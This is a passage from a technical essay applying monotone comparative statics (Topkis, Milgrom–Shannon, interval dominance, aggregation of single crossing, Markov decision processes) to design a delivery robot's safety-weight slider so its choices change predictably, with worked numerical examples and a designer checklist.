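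For example, let the ideal point be (10, 10, 10) for safety, economy and comfort, and let μ be 1. A balanced option returns (10, 2, 2) and a lopsided one returns (9.4, 10, 0). The system minimises the sum of exponentials, which at weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is 50.1 for the balanced option and 56.7 for the lopsided one. The balanced option wins because the formula mostly penalises the worst shortfall at these weights, and the lopsided option falls short by 10 on comfort. At (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) the sums are 5.45 and 5.33, so the system switches to the lopsided option and the safety return falls from 10 to 9.4. The weights on economy and comfort are now so small that the formula treats those two objectives almost like a weighted sum, and the lopsided option has the higher total. If the designer had raised the safety weight to 0.8 and left the others at 0.4, the balanced option would have remained the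 best.

A penalty that isn't multiplied by any of the weights, such as one for moving away from a reference model, makes the overall size of the weights matter as well as their ratios. The monotonicity guarantee can then fail even with only two objectives.

### Putting every choice in order

Some sliders are meant to control several objectives at once. For example, a manufacturer might offer one that moves the robot from a "thrifty" preset to a "gentle" one by changing all three weights. It would still be useful if the options had a fixed order, so that moving the slider up always moved the robot's choice in the same direction along that order, whichever options were available.

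Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2024), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, work out when this is possible for someone who chooses among lotteries, or options with uncertain outcomes. The "type" θ is a parameter of the person's preferences, which for the robot is the slider's position. Their condition requires only that, for any two options, the preference between them reverses at most once as the type rises. They prove that this holds exactly when there is some order in which higher types choose higher options from every menu, whereas Milgrom and Shannon's theorem starts from a given order.

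The condition is much harder to meet when the options include lotteries. In one example, types run from −1 to 1 and three outcomes are worth 0, θ² + 1/2 and 2. Every type ranks the three outcomes the same way, so no preference between them reverses. But a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1 to every type. Types between about −0.7 and 0.7 prefer the coin flip to the middle outcome, while types nearer either end prefer the middle outcome, so this preference reverses twice.

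Their main theorem is that, when all lotteries are available, the condition holds only if the value of option a to type θ can be written as

p(θ)·G(a) + q(θ)·H(a) + r(θ)

G and H are two fixed ways of valuing the options, and the balance between p and q shifts in one direction as the type rises. The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect any choice. If there is a lowest and a highest type, the utilities can be rescaled, without changing any type's preferences, so that each is a weighted average of the lowest and highest types' utilities. Higher types put more weight on the highest type's utility.

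A policy is a lottery over outcomes, because chance events affect how each run turns out. For the robot, the theorem therefore requires the score at each slider position to be a mixture of the scores at the two ends. With normalised weights, this means

w = (1 − λ)·w(low) + λ·w(high)

where λ rises from 0 to 1 along the slider. A slider that moves the weights along a straight segment without turning back therefore puts all choices in order. As it moves up, the robot's score under the top preset's weights never falls, and its score under the bottom preset's weights never rises.

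A bent path does not guarantee this. If the weight vector at some middle position lies off the line between the ends, some change in returns leaves the scores at both ends the same but raises the score in the middle. Making that change very slightly worse on every objective gives an option the robot rejects at both ends but accepts in the middle.

Designers can easily bend a path by accident. Suppose the unnormalised weights at the two ends are (1, 4, 16) and (16, 4, 1), with the safety weight first. Because the weights differ by large factors, the designer interpolates their logarithms, and the slider passes through (4, 4, 4) halfway. Compare an option that returns (5, 1, 5) with one that returns (4, 5, 4). The first option wins 89 to 88 at both ends but loses 44 to 52 in the middle. As the safety weight's share rises from 1/21 to 1/3 to 16/21, the safety return therefore goes from 5 to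 4 and back to 5. A straight path passes through (8.5, 4, 8.5) halfway, where the first option still wins 89 to 88.

A control for patience has the same problem. Kartik and colleagues compare two streams of payoffs over three periods, (1, 0, 6) and (0, 5, 0). A discount factor δ gives the periods weights of δ, δ² and δ³, which trace a curve as δ changes. The second stream is better only when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, so the least patient and the most patient people prefer the first stream, while those in between prefer the second.

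A robot's choices can change in a consistent order along a path and still break the return promise. This happens on the straight segment between the weights (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) from the first example. The robot switches from A to B about 69% of the way along and never switches back, but B scores lower on safety. The switch instead raises the score under the weights at the far end, from 1 to 2. A straight path can keep the return promise for safety whatever the options only if it points at the corner (1, 0, 0), where safety has all the weight. The other weights then shrink by the same proportion.

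### Regions of weights

An operator with several controls can move the weights in any direction, not just along one path. *Convex Choice* (Kartik and Kleiner, 2026) studies preferences with several parameters. It defines convex choice as the property that the parameter values at which an option is uniquely best always form a convex set, meaning the set contains the line segment between any two of its points.

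With a weighted sum, the weights at which an option is best form a convex set. The robot prefers J to J' when w·(J − J') is positive, which holds for weights on one side of a plane. An option is best where all such half-spaces overlap, and an overlap of convex sets is convex. Bachtler proves the corresponding result for weights at which an option is at least tied for best. So if the weights move along a straight line and the robot leaves an option for a strictly better one, it won't return to the first option further along the line.

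This holds only if the path is straight. Suppose an operator has three separate controls, all set to 1, and turns them up to 3 one after another. The robot ranks its options the same way at the start and at the end, because the ratios between the weights are equal, but it may use several other behaviours in between.

Tchebycheff scalarisation lacks this convexity. *Computing Tchebychev weight space decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization problems* (Perini, Helfrich and colleagues, 2022) describes the loss as the trade-off for including every option that no other option dominates. Suppose the ideal point is again (10, 10, 10), and the robot chooses between an even option, (8, 8, 8), and a comfortable one, (7, 7, 9). A slider moves the weights in a straight line from (0.5, 0, 0.5) through (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) to (0, 0.5, 0.5). The even option's largest weighted shortfall is 1 throughout,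 while the comfortable option's is 1.5 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. The robot therefore switches from the even option to the comfortable one and then back. In the first half of the path, the economy return falls from 8 to 7 as the economy weight rises.

Kartik and Kleiner prove that, under some regularity conditions, convex choice among lotteries requires preferences to take one of two forms. Either a single weighted total of the parameters determines every preference, or the preferences can be written as v(a)·θ + c(a), where the vector v(a) and the number c(a) depend on the option a but not on the parameters θ. Weighted sums fit the second form, with v(a) equal to the return vector and c(a) equal to zero. A fixed penalty can serve as c(a), so it keeps the regions convex even though it undermines proportional shrinking.

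A designer can lose convexity by applying a nonlinear function to each run's score. Suppose the designer, to discourage erratic results, has the robot maximise the average square root of its weighted score per run. A steady behaviour always earns 3.5 on both safety and economy. An erratic one earns 8 on one of them and 0 on the other, with equal probability. At weights (0.5, 0.5), the robot chooses the erratic behaviour, which scores 2 against 1.87 for the steady one. At (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), the erratic behaviour scores only 1.79, so the robot chooses the steady one. Raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore lowers the average safety return from 4 to 3.5, even with two objectives and no errors.

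Straight paths also reduce the number of comparisons needed to check a slider. Kartik and colleagues show that, under a strict version of their condition, if no type prefers a neighbour's choice to its own, then no type prefers any other choice on the list. An inspector can therefore check a straight slider with eleven positions using 20 comparisons instead of 110. Each comparison tests whether, under one position's weights, that position's behaviour scores at least as well as a neighbour's. There may still be a better behaviour that the robot doesn't show at any position.

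### Design rules for a slider

The simplest safe design stores an unnormalised weight for each objective and lets each control change only one of them. The software divides the weights by their sum before passing them to the network, so the weights of the other objectives keep their ratios to one another. A slider that stores normalised weights loses the ratio between economy and comfort once safety reaches 1, so it has no rule for dividing the remaining weight between them when the user lowers safety again. The stored weights should also stay above zero, because otherwise the robot may treat a wasteful route as equal to an economical one that is just as safe.

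One control can cover several objectives if it multiplies their stored weights by the same factor. For example, a control labelled "gentle" might scale the weights on safety and comfort together. It then acts as a single weight on a fixed blend of the two, so raising it can't lower the blended return, though it can lower the return on either objective.

A slider between two presets should move in a straight line between their normalised weight vectors. Its steps can be uneven, with finer ones where behaviour changes quickly. Its label should name the preset at the far end rather than a single objective, because the monotonicity guarantee applies to the score under that preset's weights. If the slider runs through three presets that don't lie on one line, the manufacturer can guarantee monotonicity between neighbouring presets but not across the whole range.

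The units of each objective must stay fixed while the slider moves. Recalculating them at each setting can bend a path that looks straight on the control panel. Making the same change of units at every setting, such as measuring economy in cents instead of euros, keeps straight paths straight and leaves the corners in place.

A weighted sum misses some trade-offs, which *ParetoChat* (2026) calls unsupported. A designer who needs them can switch to Tchebycheff scalarisation, as *Divide and Learn* does for its four-objective hardware problems. With a fixed tie-break, the return promise then still holds for single-objective controls, as long as the other weights shrink in proportion. However, the manufacturer should no longer promise that a slider between presets puts the robot's choices in order.

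## When the actions themselves move in one direction

The return guarantee can hold even if a robot's speed falls and then rises again as its safety weight increases. Suppose the delivery robot has three speeds and can drive fast only in a fenced lane, which is very safe but adds a long detour. Its safety weight is w and its economy weight is 1.

| Speed | Safety | Economy | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1.6 | Score at w = 3 |
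| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| Medium | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Fast | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 18 |

The best speed is medium up to a safety weight of 1.5, slow from there to 1.75, and fast above that. The safety return rises from 3 to 4 to 6, as it must for an exact optimiser. But an inspector who measures the robot's speed and expects a higher safety weight to mean slower driving would see the robot slow down and then speed up.

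The promise about speed fails because safety is not monotone in speed. The safety return is 6 for fast, 3 for medium and 4 for slow, so reversing the order doesn't help either. In *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019) work out which orders can succeed if choices from every menu must rise with the parameter. Such an order must rank one option above another whenever raising the parameter can switch the preference from the second to the first. For the robot, this leaves only the order medium, slow, fast, in which the safety returns increase.

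### Increasing differences

Let x be the action, S(x) its safety return and E(x) its economy return, so the payoff is f(x, w) = w·S(x) + E(x). Increasing differences requires that the gain from a higher action never shrinks as w rises. Since w multiplies only S, this means S must never fall as x rises. E can depend on x in any way.

Topkis's theorem for a single number x is that, under increasing differences, the best action never falls as the parameter rises, apart from ties. Sarver gives a one-line proof. Suppose x is best at w, x' is best at a higher weight w', and x' is the lower action. Then

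0 ≤ f(x, w) − f(x', w) ≤ f(x, w') − f(x', w') ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because x is best at w, the second because of increasing differences, and the third because x' is best at w'. Both differences are therefore zero, so the two actions tie at both weights.

Because of such ties, the theorem compares whole sets of best actions, using the strong set order. A set B is higher than a set A in this order if, for every a in A and b in B, the smaller of the two belongs to A and the larger belongs to B. For example, if actions are numbered by their level of caution, {2, 3} is higher than {1, 2}. But {2, 4} is not higher than {1, 3}, because when a is 3 and b is 2, the smaller number is 2, which is not in {1, 3}.

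When the sets of best actions rise in this sense, so do their largest and smallest members. So a robot that always picks the most cautious of its best actions satisfies the action promise, but one that breaks ties at random may not. If safety strictly rises with the action, no two actions can tie at both weights, so the promise holds however the robot breaks ties.

A strict rise in safety also helps when the robot is only nearly optimal. Suppose each step up in caution adds at least c to the safety return. The earlier bound limits a fall in safety to (e + e')/d, where the optimality gaps e and e' are now measured in the situation at hand. Caution can therefore fall by at most (e + e')/(d·c) steps. If both gaps are 0.05, the weight rises by 0.5 and each step adds at least 1, the bound is 0.2 steps. Because caution changes only in whole steps, it doesn't fall at all.

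These arguments treat the action as a single choice. If the action also affects which situations the robot faces later, S and E must include the later scores, and increasing differences becomes harder to establish.

### Single crossing

Increasing differences is a stricter condition than necessary. Suppose safety has weight w and economy has weight 1 − w, and a higher action adds 1 to safety and 2 to economy. The gain from choosing the higher action is w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w, which shrinks as w rises. But the gain is positive at every weight, so raising w never causes a switch to the lower action.

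Milgrom and Shannon replaced increasing differences with single crossing. If a higher action is at least as good as a lower one at some weight, it must be at least as good at every higher weight, and if it is strictly better, it must stay strictly better. Only the ranking of actions matters, so the condition still holds after any rescaling of the payoff that preserves the ranking, even one that depends on the weight. Suppose actions are single numbers, x is best at w, and a lower action x' is best at a higher weight w'. By single crossing, x is at least as good as x' at w', so x is also best there. If x were strictly better than x' at w, it would also be strictly better at w', and x' could not be best there. So both actions are best at both weights.

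With a weighted sum and a slider that covers all positive weights, single crossing fails exactly when some higher action is less safe but more economical than a lower one. On a shorter slider, single crossing may hold even then. In the opening example, with slower counted as higher, medium beats fast until the safety weight reaches 5/3, and slow beats fast until it reaches 1.75. If the manufacturer caps the slider at 1.6, neither preference reverses on the slider, and the only remaining switch is from medium to slow. The promise about speed then holds, even though safety still isn't monotone in speed.

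### What "necessary" means

Milgrom and Shannon describe their condition as necessary as well as sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on which menus the guarantee covers. If the robot could also drive very slowly along a new path that scores 7 for safety and 6 for economy, it would do so at every weight. Its speed would then never change, even though single crossing still fails for the other three speeds. If roadworks closed the path, the earlier reversal would return.

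Single crossing is necessary if the best action must rise with the weight on every possible menu. Sarver's proof needs only menus of two actions. If a robot prefers the higher of two actions at one weight and the lower one at a larger weight, its best action falls as the weight rises whenever only those two are available. A delivery robot's menu changes from street to street, so requiring this on every menu is realistic.

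Increasing differences is also necessary if the guarantee must hold under any change in the cost of the action. Sarver considers payoffs of the form f(x, t) − p·x, where p is the price per unit of the action, and proves that single crossing holds for every p only if f has increasing differences. The capped slider shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose electricity becomes more expensive, so that each step of caution costs an extra 0.5. Fast then scores 6w, medium 3w + 4.5 and slow 4w + 2.5. As the safety weight rises past 1.5, which is still below the cap, the robot switches from medium to fast.

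### Actions with several parts

A robot usually decides several things at once, such as whether to slow down and whether to run a second sensor scan at each doorway. One combination of choices is higher than another if none of its choices is lower. Some combinations can't be ranked against each other. For example, slowing down without a second scan is neither higher nor lower than running a second scan without slowing down.

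The theory handles such pairs with two operations. The join of two actions takes the larger value of each part, and the meet takes the smaller. The join of slowing and checking is doing both, and their meet is doing neither. A set of actions is a lattice if it contains the join and meet of every pair. If the robot's computer is too slow to do both, the remaining three options don't form a lattice. The strong set order works as before, with meet and join in place of smaller and larger.

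Topkis's general theorem needs a lattice of actions, increasing differences between the action and the parameter, and a payoff that is supermodular in the action. Supermodularity means that for any two actions x and x',

f(join) + f(meet) ≥ f(x) + f(x')

or, in the example, that slowing adds at least as much to the payoff when the robot also checks as when it doesn't. For x best at w and x' best at w', the proof adds one link to the earlier chain:

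0 ≤ f(x, w) − f(meet, w) ≤ f(join, w) − f(x', w) ≤ f(join, w') − f(x', w') ≤ 0

The second inequality is the new step, and it follows from supermodularity. All the differences are zero, so the meet is also best at w and the join is also best at w', as the strong set order requires.

Precautions often fail this condition because they prevent the same accidents. Suppose slowing and checking have these effects:

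| Precautions | Safety | Cost | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slowing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Checking | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.3 | 2.9 |

Each precaution adds safety whether or not the robot takes the other, so increasing differences holds. But slowing down adds 2 on its own and only 0.2 when the robot also checks. At a safety weight of 1 the robot slows down, and at 2 it returns to full speed and checks instead. It does both only above a weight of 5. The safety return rises throughout, from 2 to 3 to 3.2, but a manufacturer who had promised that more weight on safety never switches off a precaution would have broken that promise.

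Amir and Rietzke separate the parameter's direct effect on each part of the action, with the other parts held fixed, from its indirect effect, in which the parts respond to one another. Sarver gives a smooth example where the two effects conflict. The payoff is 3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y², so raising t increases the marginal payoff of both x and y. But raising either x or y lowers the marginal payoff of the other, and t has a larger direct effect on x. For t between 2/5 and 4, the solution is x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6, so y falls as t rises.

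### Quasisupermodularity

Milgrom and Shannon weaken supermodularity in the same way they weaken increasing differences, by using only the ranking of actions. A payoff is quasisupermodular if, whenever x is at least as good as the meet of x and x', their join is at least as good as x', and likewise for "strictly better". In the example, if slowing is worthwhile without checking, it must still be worthwhile with checking, though the gain may be smaller. The same must hold with slowing and checking swapped.

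For instance, suppose the robot has to slow down for a scan anyway, so that doing both costs 2.6 instead of 3.5. At a safety weight of 2, taking both precautions now scores 3.8, against 3 for slowing, 3.5 for checking and 0 for neither. The payoff is quasisupermodular, because each precaution improves the score with or without the other, but it is not supermodular, because 3.8 + 0 is less than 3 + 3.5.

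In their full theorem, the set of best actions rises whenever the parameter rises, the menu rises in the strong set order, or both, if and only if the payoff is quasisupermodular in the action and satisfies single crossing. When the action is a single number, quasisupermodularity holds automatically.

Quasisupermodularity is necessary because the menu can change. With the original costs and a safety weight of 1, a robot with no scanner can do nothing or slow, and it slows. If a new rule then makes checking compulsory, the robot must choose between checking alone and checking and slowing together. The second menu is higher than the first, but the robot stops slowing even though the weights haven't changed, because checking alone scores 0.5 and doing both scores −0.3.

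The result for rising menus also helps designers who want to restrict the robot in cautious mode. Unlike the return guarantee, the action promise doesn't need the same menu at both weights, provided the menu rises in the strong set order. If cautious mode removes fast from a menu of fast, medium and slow, the menu rises and the promise holds under single crossing. If it removes only medium, the menu doesn't rise, and a robot that used to drive at medium speed might now drive fast.

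Limited budgets are harder to handle. Suppose each use of a precaution takes one unit of battery, and a larger battery raises the budget from one unit to two. The robot could previously slow down once, (1, 0), and can now check twice, (0, 2). Their join, (1, 2), takes three units, so the larger budget is not higher in the strong set order. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) uses a weaker order that follows one part of the action at a time. This order lets the comparison move just some of the checking from one plan to the other. Moving one unit gives (1, 1), which fits the larger budget, and (0, 1), which fits the smaller one. The paper gives conditions under which the part being followed rises with the budget and the parameter. If only the budget changes, it is enough for the payoff to be supermodular, and concave in every direction that leaves that part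 unchanged. The budget comparison works with up to two parts that come in whole units but can fail with three.

### Menus without gaps

Requiring a promise to hold on every menu can be excessive. If a robot can keep any distance from pedestrians up to some limit, its menu has no gaps, and it never has to choose between very close and very far with nothing in between. Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, developed a weaker condition for this case. Their interval dominance order applies the single-crossing test only to pairs of actions where the higher action is, at the lower parameter value, at least as good as everything between the two. They prove that if this condition holds, the best actions rise on every menu without gaps. Conversely, if the best actions rise on all such menus, interval dominance must hold, provided the payoff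 at the higher parameter value has a maximum on each of them.

Suppose the robot can pass pedestrians at four distances. At half a metre it often has to brake, and at two metres it strays into a cycle lane.

| Distance | Safety | Economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 2 | 4 |
| 1 m | 5 | 7 |
| 1.5 m | 6 | 6 |
| 2 m | 1 | 5 |

The best distance is 1 metre up to a safety weight of 1 and 1.5 metres above it. Single crossing fails because 2 metres is less safe but more economical than 0.5 metres, so the preference between them reverses at a weight of 1. Interval dominance, the weaker condition, holds because 2 metres is never as good as 1.5 metres, so the test never applies to it. This depends on the middle distances being available. If parked bicycles leave room to pass only at 0.5 or 2 metres, the robot passes at 2 metres at low safety weights and 0.5 metres at high ones.

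Quah and Strulovici provide a simple test for interval dominance when payoffs are differentiable. Let f be the payoff at the lower setting and g the payoff at the higher one. Interval dominance holds if g'(x) ≥ α(x)·f'(x) for some positive function α that never falls as x rises. If α is constant, single crossing also holds.

The test can be applied to deciding when to stop an activity that brings a stream of gains and losses. Lowering the discount rate from δ to δ' multiplies the slope of the total value at time x by exp((δ − δ')·x), which rises with x. The best stopping time for a given stream therefore never gets earlier as the system becomes more patient, even if the stream switches between gains and losses many times. By contrast, a control for patience can reverse the system's preference between two arbitrary payoff streams twice.

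### Adding up over situations

A robot often has to act without knowing which situation it is in, so it maximises an average over the possibilities. Averaging preserves increasing differences, because if the gain in each situation never shrinks, neither does the average gain, but it may not preserve single crossing. A plain weighted sum keeps the monotonicity guarantee if higher actions are safer in every situation, but applying a nonlinear function to each run's score can break it.

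Suppose the robot must choose between a cautious and a brisk program before it knows whether the street will be wide or narrow, and the two are equally likely. It maximises the average square root of its weighted score. On wide streets, the cautious program scores 1 for safety and 1 for economy, while the brisk program scores 1 and 0. On narrow streets, the cautious program scores 2 and 4, while the brisk program scores 1 and 8. The table lists how much better the cautious program does.

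| Safety weight | Wide street | Narrow street | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.00 | −0.83 | +0.09 |
| 1 | +0.41 | −0.55 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +0.24 | 0.00 | +0.12 |

If the robot knew the street type, raising the safety weight would never make it switch from the cautious program to the brisk one. On wide streets the cautious program is always better, and on narrow streets the brisk program is better until the two tie at a weight of 4. But the robot doesn't know the street type, and the average difference between the programs changes sign twice as the weight rises. The robot therefore chooses the cautious program at a weight of 0, the brisk one at 1 and the cautious one again at 4. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 also lowers its average safety return from 1.5 to 1.

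*Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2012) shows that a condition called signed-ratio monotonicity rules this out. Let g(w) be the gain from the higher action in a situation where that gain is negative, and h(w) the gain in a situation where it is positive. The condition requires that the ratio of loss to gain, −g(w)/h(w), does not rise with w. In the table, the ratio rises from 0.83 at weight 0 to 1.33 at weight 1. Two single-crossing functions satisfy the condition if and only if every sum of them with non-negative coefficients is single-crossing.

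The condition is necessary because the coefficients can be chosen freely. At any weight w where g is negative and h positive, setting α = −g(w)/h(w) makes α·h + g zero. If the sum is single-crossing, it can't be negative at a higher weight w', so −g(w')/h(w') can't exceed α. For the robot, the coefficients are the probabilities of the two street types, so the guarantee holds for a program that meets the condition, however common narrow streets are.

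With more than two situations, it is enough that every pair passes the test, but it is not enough that each situation passes with the next in a chain. In an example from Quah and Strulovici, the function s² + 1 passes with both s³ and exp(−s), but s³ and exp(−s) fail with each other.

The theorem also applies to a firm that doesn't know the demand for its product and may be risk-averse. If its absolute risk aversion declines with profit, and other conditions hold, the firm produces more when its marginal cost falls. Extra output pays off when demand is strong and profits are already high. The robot has the opposite pattern, because caution helps on wide streets, where its scores are low. A higher safety weight raises all the scores, and the square root flattens most quickly at low values, so the gain from caution on wide streets shrinks faster than the loss elsewhere.

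Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (December 2025) connected the condition to risk aversion in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*. One decision maker is less risk-averse than another if, whenever the first prefers a sure outcome to a lottery, the second does too. They prove that each rise in a parameter makes a decision maker weakly more risk-averse exactly when the preference between any two sure outcomes is single-crossing and the payoff differences between each outcome and all the others satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. The proof works because the advantage of a sure outcome over a lottery is an average of its advantages over the lottery's possible results. *Playing it Safe* (2023) similarly describes signed-ratio monotonicity as a generalised form of increased concavity.

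The result gives a designer a precise meaning for a control labelled "avoid risks". Suppose a robot values a damaged parcel at 0, a late one at 6 and a punctual one at 10. It chooses a shortcut that risks damage over a route that is certain to be late if the chance of damage is below 40%. If a higher setting raises the value of a late parcel to 8, the limit drops to 20%. The control must leave the ranking of sure outcomes unchanged, so an ordinary safety weight that can reverse this ranking doesn't qualify. Curello and colleagues point out that the theorem's 2012 statement omits the requirement that each function be single-crossing. A designer who checks only the ratios could therefore miss a case where the preference for caution reverses by itself.

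### Comparing only two settings

Many products have a few modes instead of a continuous slider. To compare two modes, Milgrom and Shannon's theorem requires the payoff to be quasisupermodular in both. Amir and Rietzke prove that one quasisupermodular objective between the two is enough, and that it can be one of the two. An objective lies between a lower and an upper one if, for any two ordered actions, the higher action scores better under the intermediate objective whenever it does under the lower one, and scores better under the upper objective whenever it does under the intermediate one. If every precaution adds safety, the payoff at any intermediate weight lies between the payoffs of the two modes.

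For the robot that can take both precautions at a cost of 2.6, checking alone is worthwhile at a safety weight of 1, with a score of 0.5, but adding it to slowing lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. The payoff is therefore not quasisupermodular at 1, but it is at 2, which is enough for this comparison. The robot slows at 1 and takes both precautions at 2. With the original cost of 3.5, quasisupermodularity fails at every weight from 0.5 to 5. No other suitable objective can exist between the weights 1 and 2 either, because the robot drops a precaution.

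In Amir and Rietzke's standard case, the payoff is F(a) + t·f(a), where t is negative under a tax and positive under a subsidy. For a robot, F can be the payoff in normal mode, f the safety return, and t the difference between the current safety weight and the normal one. If the normal payoff is quasisupermodular and every precaution adds safety, the best actions rise from brisk mode to normal mode and from normal mode to cautious mode. This holds even if the precautions are substitutes in brisk and cautious modes. If every precaution strictly adds safety, each best action in cautious mode is at least as high as each best action in brisk mode, so ties don't matter. However, the best actions in two cautious modes with different safety weights could still be in the wrong order.

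The method also works when no single weight connects the two objectives. Amir and Rietzke compare a polluting firm under an emissions tax with the same firm under a research subsidy, using the firm's objective with neither policy as the intermediate step. Output and research are both at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax. A manufacturer could similarly compare a mode that penalises scans with one that rewards slow driving.

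### A checklist for designers

1. Choose an order on actions for each type of situation, since slower driving isn't safer everywhere.

2. Look for pairs in which the higher action is less safe but more economical. If it gives up s units of safety for e units of economy, the preference reverses at a safety weight of e/s when the economy weight is 1. Keep the slider below the lowest such value, or remove one of the two actions. A cap needs rechecking whenever costs change.

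3. If the action has several parts, test them two at a time, for every setting of the others. If the safety and economy returns are both supermodular, the weighted sum is supermodular at every weight. Quasisupermodularity doesn't survive addition in this way, so it needs a separate check at each weight.

4. If precautions substitute for each other, consider offering them as nested packages. With only neither, slowing and both on the menu, the actions form a single ladder on which safety rises. At the original costs, the robot starts slowing at a weight of 0.5, adds checking at about 2.1, and never drops a precaution. The price is a lower score at some weights, such as 3 instead of 3.5 at a weight of 2.

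5. List the ways in which the menu can change. Interval dominance is enough if obstacles and rules remove actions only from the ends of the range. If they can also remove actions from the middle, every pair must satisfy single crossing.

6. If the robot averages a nonlinear score over situations it can't tell apart, tabulate the gain from the higher action in each situation. Each gain must be single-crossing, and the ratio of loss to gain must not rise for any pair of situations.

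7. For a product with three modes, start with the normal one. If its payoff is quasisupermodular and every precaution adds safety, the other two need no test for complementarity.

8. Make the robot choose the highest of its best actions when they tie, unless safety strictly rises with the action.

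## Decisions that unfold over time

A delivery robot makes thousands of choices in a run, and each one affects the situations it meets next.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of decisions that unfold over time is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. In the multi-objective version that de las Heras Molins and colleagues use, the reward is a vector with one entry for each objective.

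The same return guarantee holds however many steps a run has, because the two-inequality proof compares policies only by their return vectors.

Promises about actions are harder to keep, because the value of an action includes everything it leads to. With the economy weight fixed at 1, let the reward at each step be r = w·S + E, where S and E are the safety and economy rewards. The value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is

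Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · (expected value of V at the next state)

where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions. For the action to rise with w, Q has to meet the conditions of the previous section, and it is not enough that r does.

### A two-step example

Suppose the robot reaches an unlit stretch of pavement late in the afternoon. It can go slowly and finish in the dark, or go fast and finish before dark.

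| First action | Safety now | Safety later | Economy | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 1 | 0 | 4 | w + 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3w + 1 |

The scores tie at a safety weight of 1.5, and above that the best first action switches from slow to fast. Going slowly is one point safer in the immediate reward, so an engineer who checked only that reward would wrongly conclude that more weight on safety never makes the robot drive faster. The safety return rises from 1 to 3 at the switch, as it must.

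The result also depends on the discount factor β, by which the robot multiplies later safety. The robot switches at a weight of 3/(3β − 1), which is about 1.8 for β = 0.9 and 6 for β = 0.5. If β is 1/3 or less, it never switches. Whether the promise about speed holds can therefore depend on a training setting that the operator never sees.

### When no order on actions works

In that example the first action changes only once, so the guarantee would hold if "fast" were ranked as the higher action. When there is only one choice, ranking the options by safety return always gives an order for which the guarantee holds, provided the optimiser is exact. With several steps there may be no such order for the first action, because the first action doesn't determine the rest of the plan.

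| Plan | Safety | Economy | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow, then the car park | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Fast, then the main road | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 11.5 |
| Slow, then the canal path | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |

The robot starts slowly when the safety weight is at most 0.5, fast when it is between 0.5 and 2, and slowly again when it is above 2. The starting speed is therefore not monotone in the safety weight, whichever speed is ranked higher, even though the safety return rises from 1 to 3 to 5.

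The same table shows a problem with raising the weight for only part of a run. De las Heras Molins and colleagues mention that preferences might change during an episode. Suppose the operator normally uses a weight of 1 but raises it to 2.5 for the first step only. The robot starts slowly because it plans to take the canal path. When the weight returns to 1, it takes the car park instead, which now scores 6 against the canal path's 5. Its safety return is 1, but would have been 3 if the operator had left the weight at 1. The robot's choice at each step was optimal on the assumption that the current weight would last, and the return guarantee depends on the same assumption.

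### Policies that rise with the state

Most of the research on monotone policies asks whether the best action rises with the state, for instance whether an operator should repair a machine more readily as it wears out. Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process*, lists the textbook conditions. Let the state be how clean the robot's sensors are and the action how carefully it drives. The conditions are then:

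1. For each action, the reward never falls as the sensors get cleaner.
2. For each action, cleaner sensors now make cleaner sensors more likely at the next step, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.
3. The reward is supermodular in state and action, so careful driving adds at least as much to the reward when the sensors are clean as when they are dirty.
4. The transitions are supermodular too. For any level of cleanliness, careful driving adds at least as much to the probability of reaching that level or better when the sensors are already clean.

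If the run has a fixed end, any final reward must also rise with the state. The first two conditions ensure that V rises with the state. The fourth concerns the probability of reaching better states, so it has implications for value only if those states are worth more. The third and fourth conditions together then make Q supermodular, and Topkis's theorem implies that the best action rises with the state.

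A value function that rises with the state doesn't by itself guarantee a monotone policy. *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2026) studies when to activate a process that keeps changing and that the decision maker can't fully observe. The future values of activating it and of leaving it alone both rise with the state, but the difference between them may not, so the general model needs further conditions.

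These numbers satisfy all four conditions at every safety weight:

| Sensors | Driving | Safety | Economy | Chance of clean sensors next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty | Brisk | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Dirty | Careful | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Clean | Brisk | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Clean | Careful | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose a run has two steps and no discounting. At the last step, the robot drives carefully above a weight of 1.5 if its sensors are clean and above 3 if they are dirty. At the first step, these thresholds fall to about 1.15 and 2.36, because careful driving also keeps mud off the sensors. A short-sighted robot, which considers only the immediate reward, would use the last-step thresholds at both steps, so it would never be more careful than the optimal robot. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) gives a general result of this kind, in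 which the short-sighted policy is a lower bound on the optimal policy. The bound requires that higher actions lead to better states. This condition failed on the unlit pavement, where slow driving led to a worse state and the short-sighted robot was too slow.

### From the state to the weight

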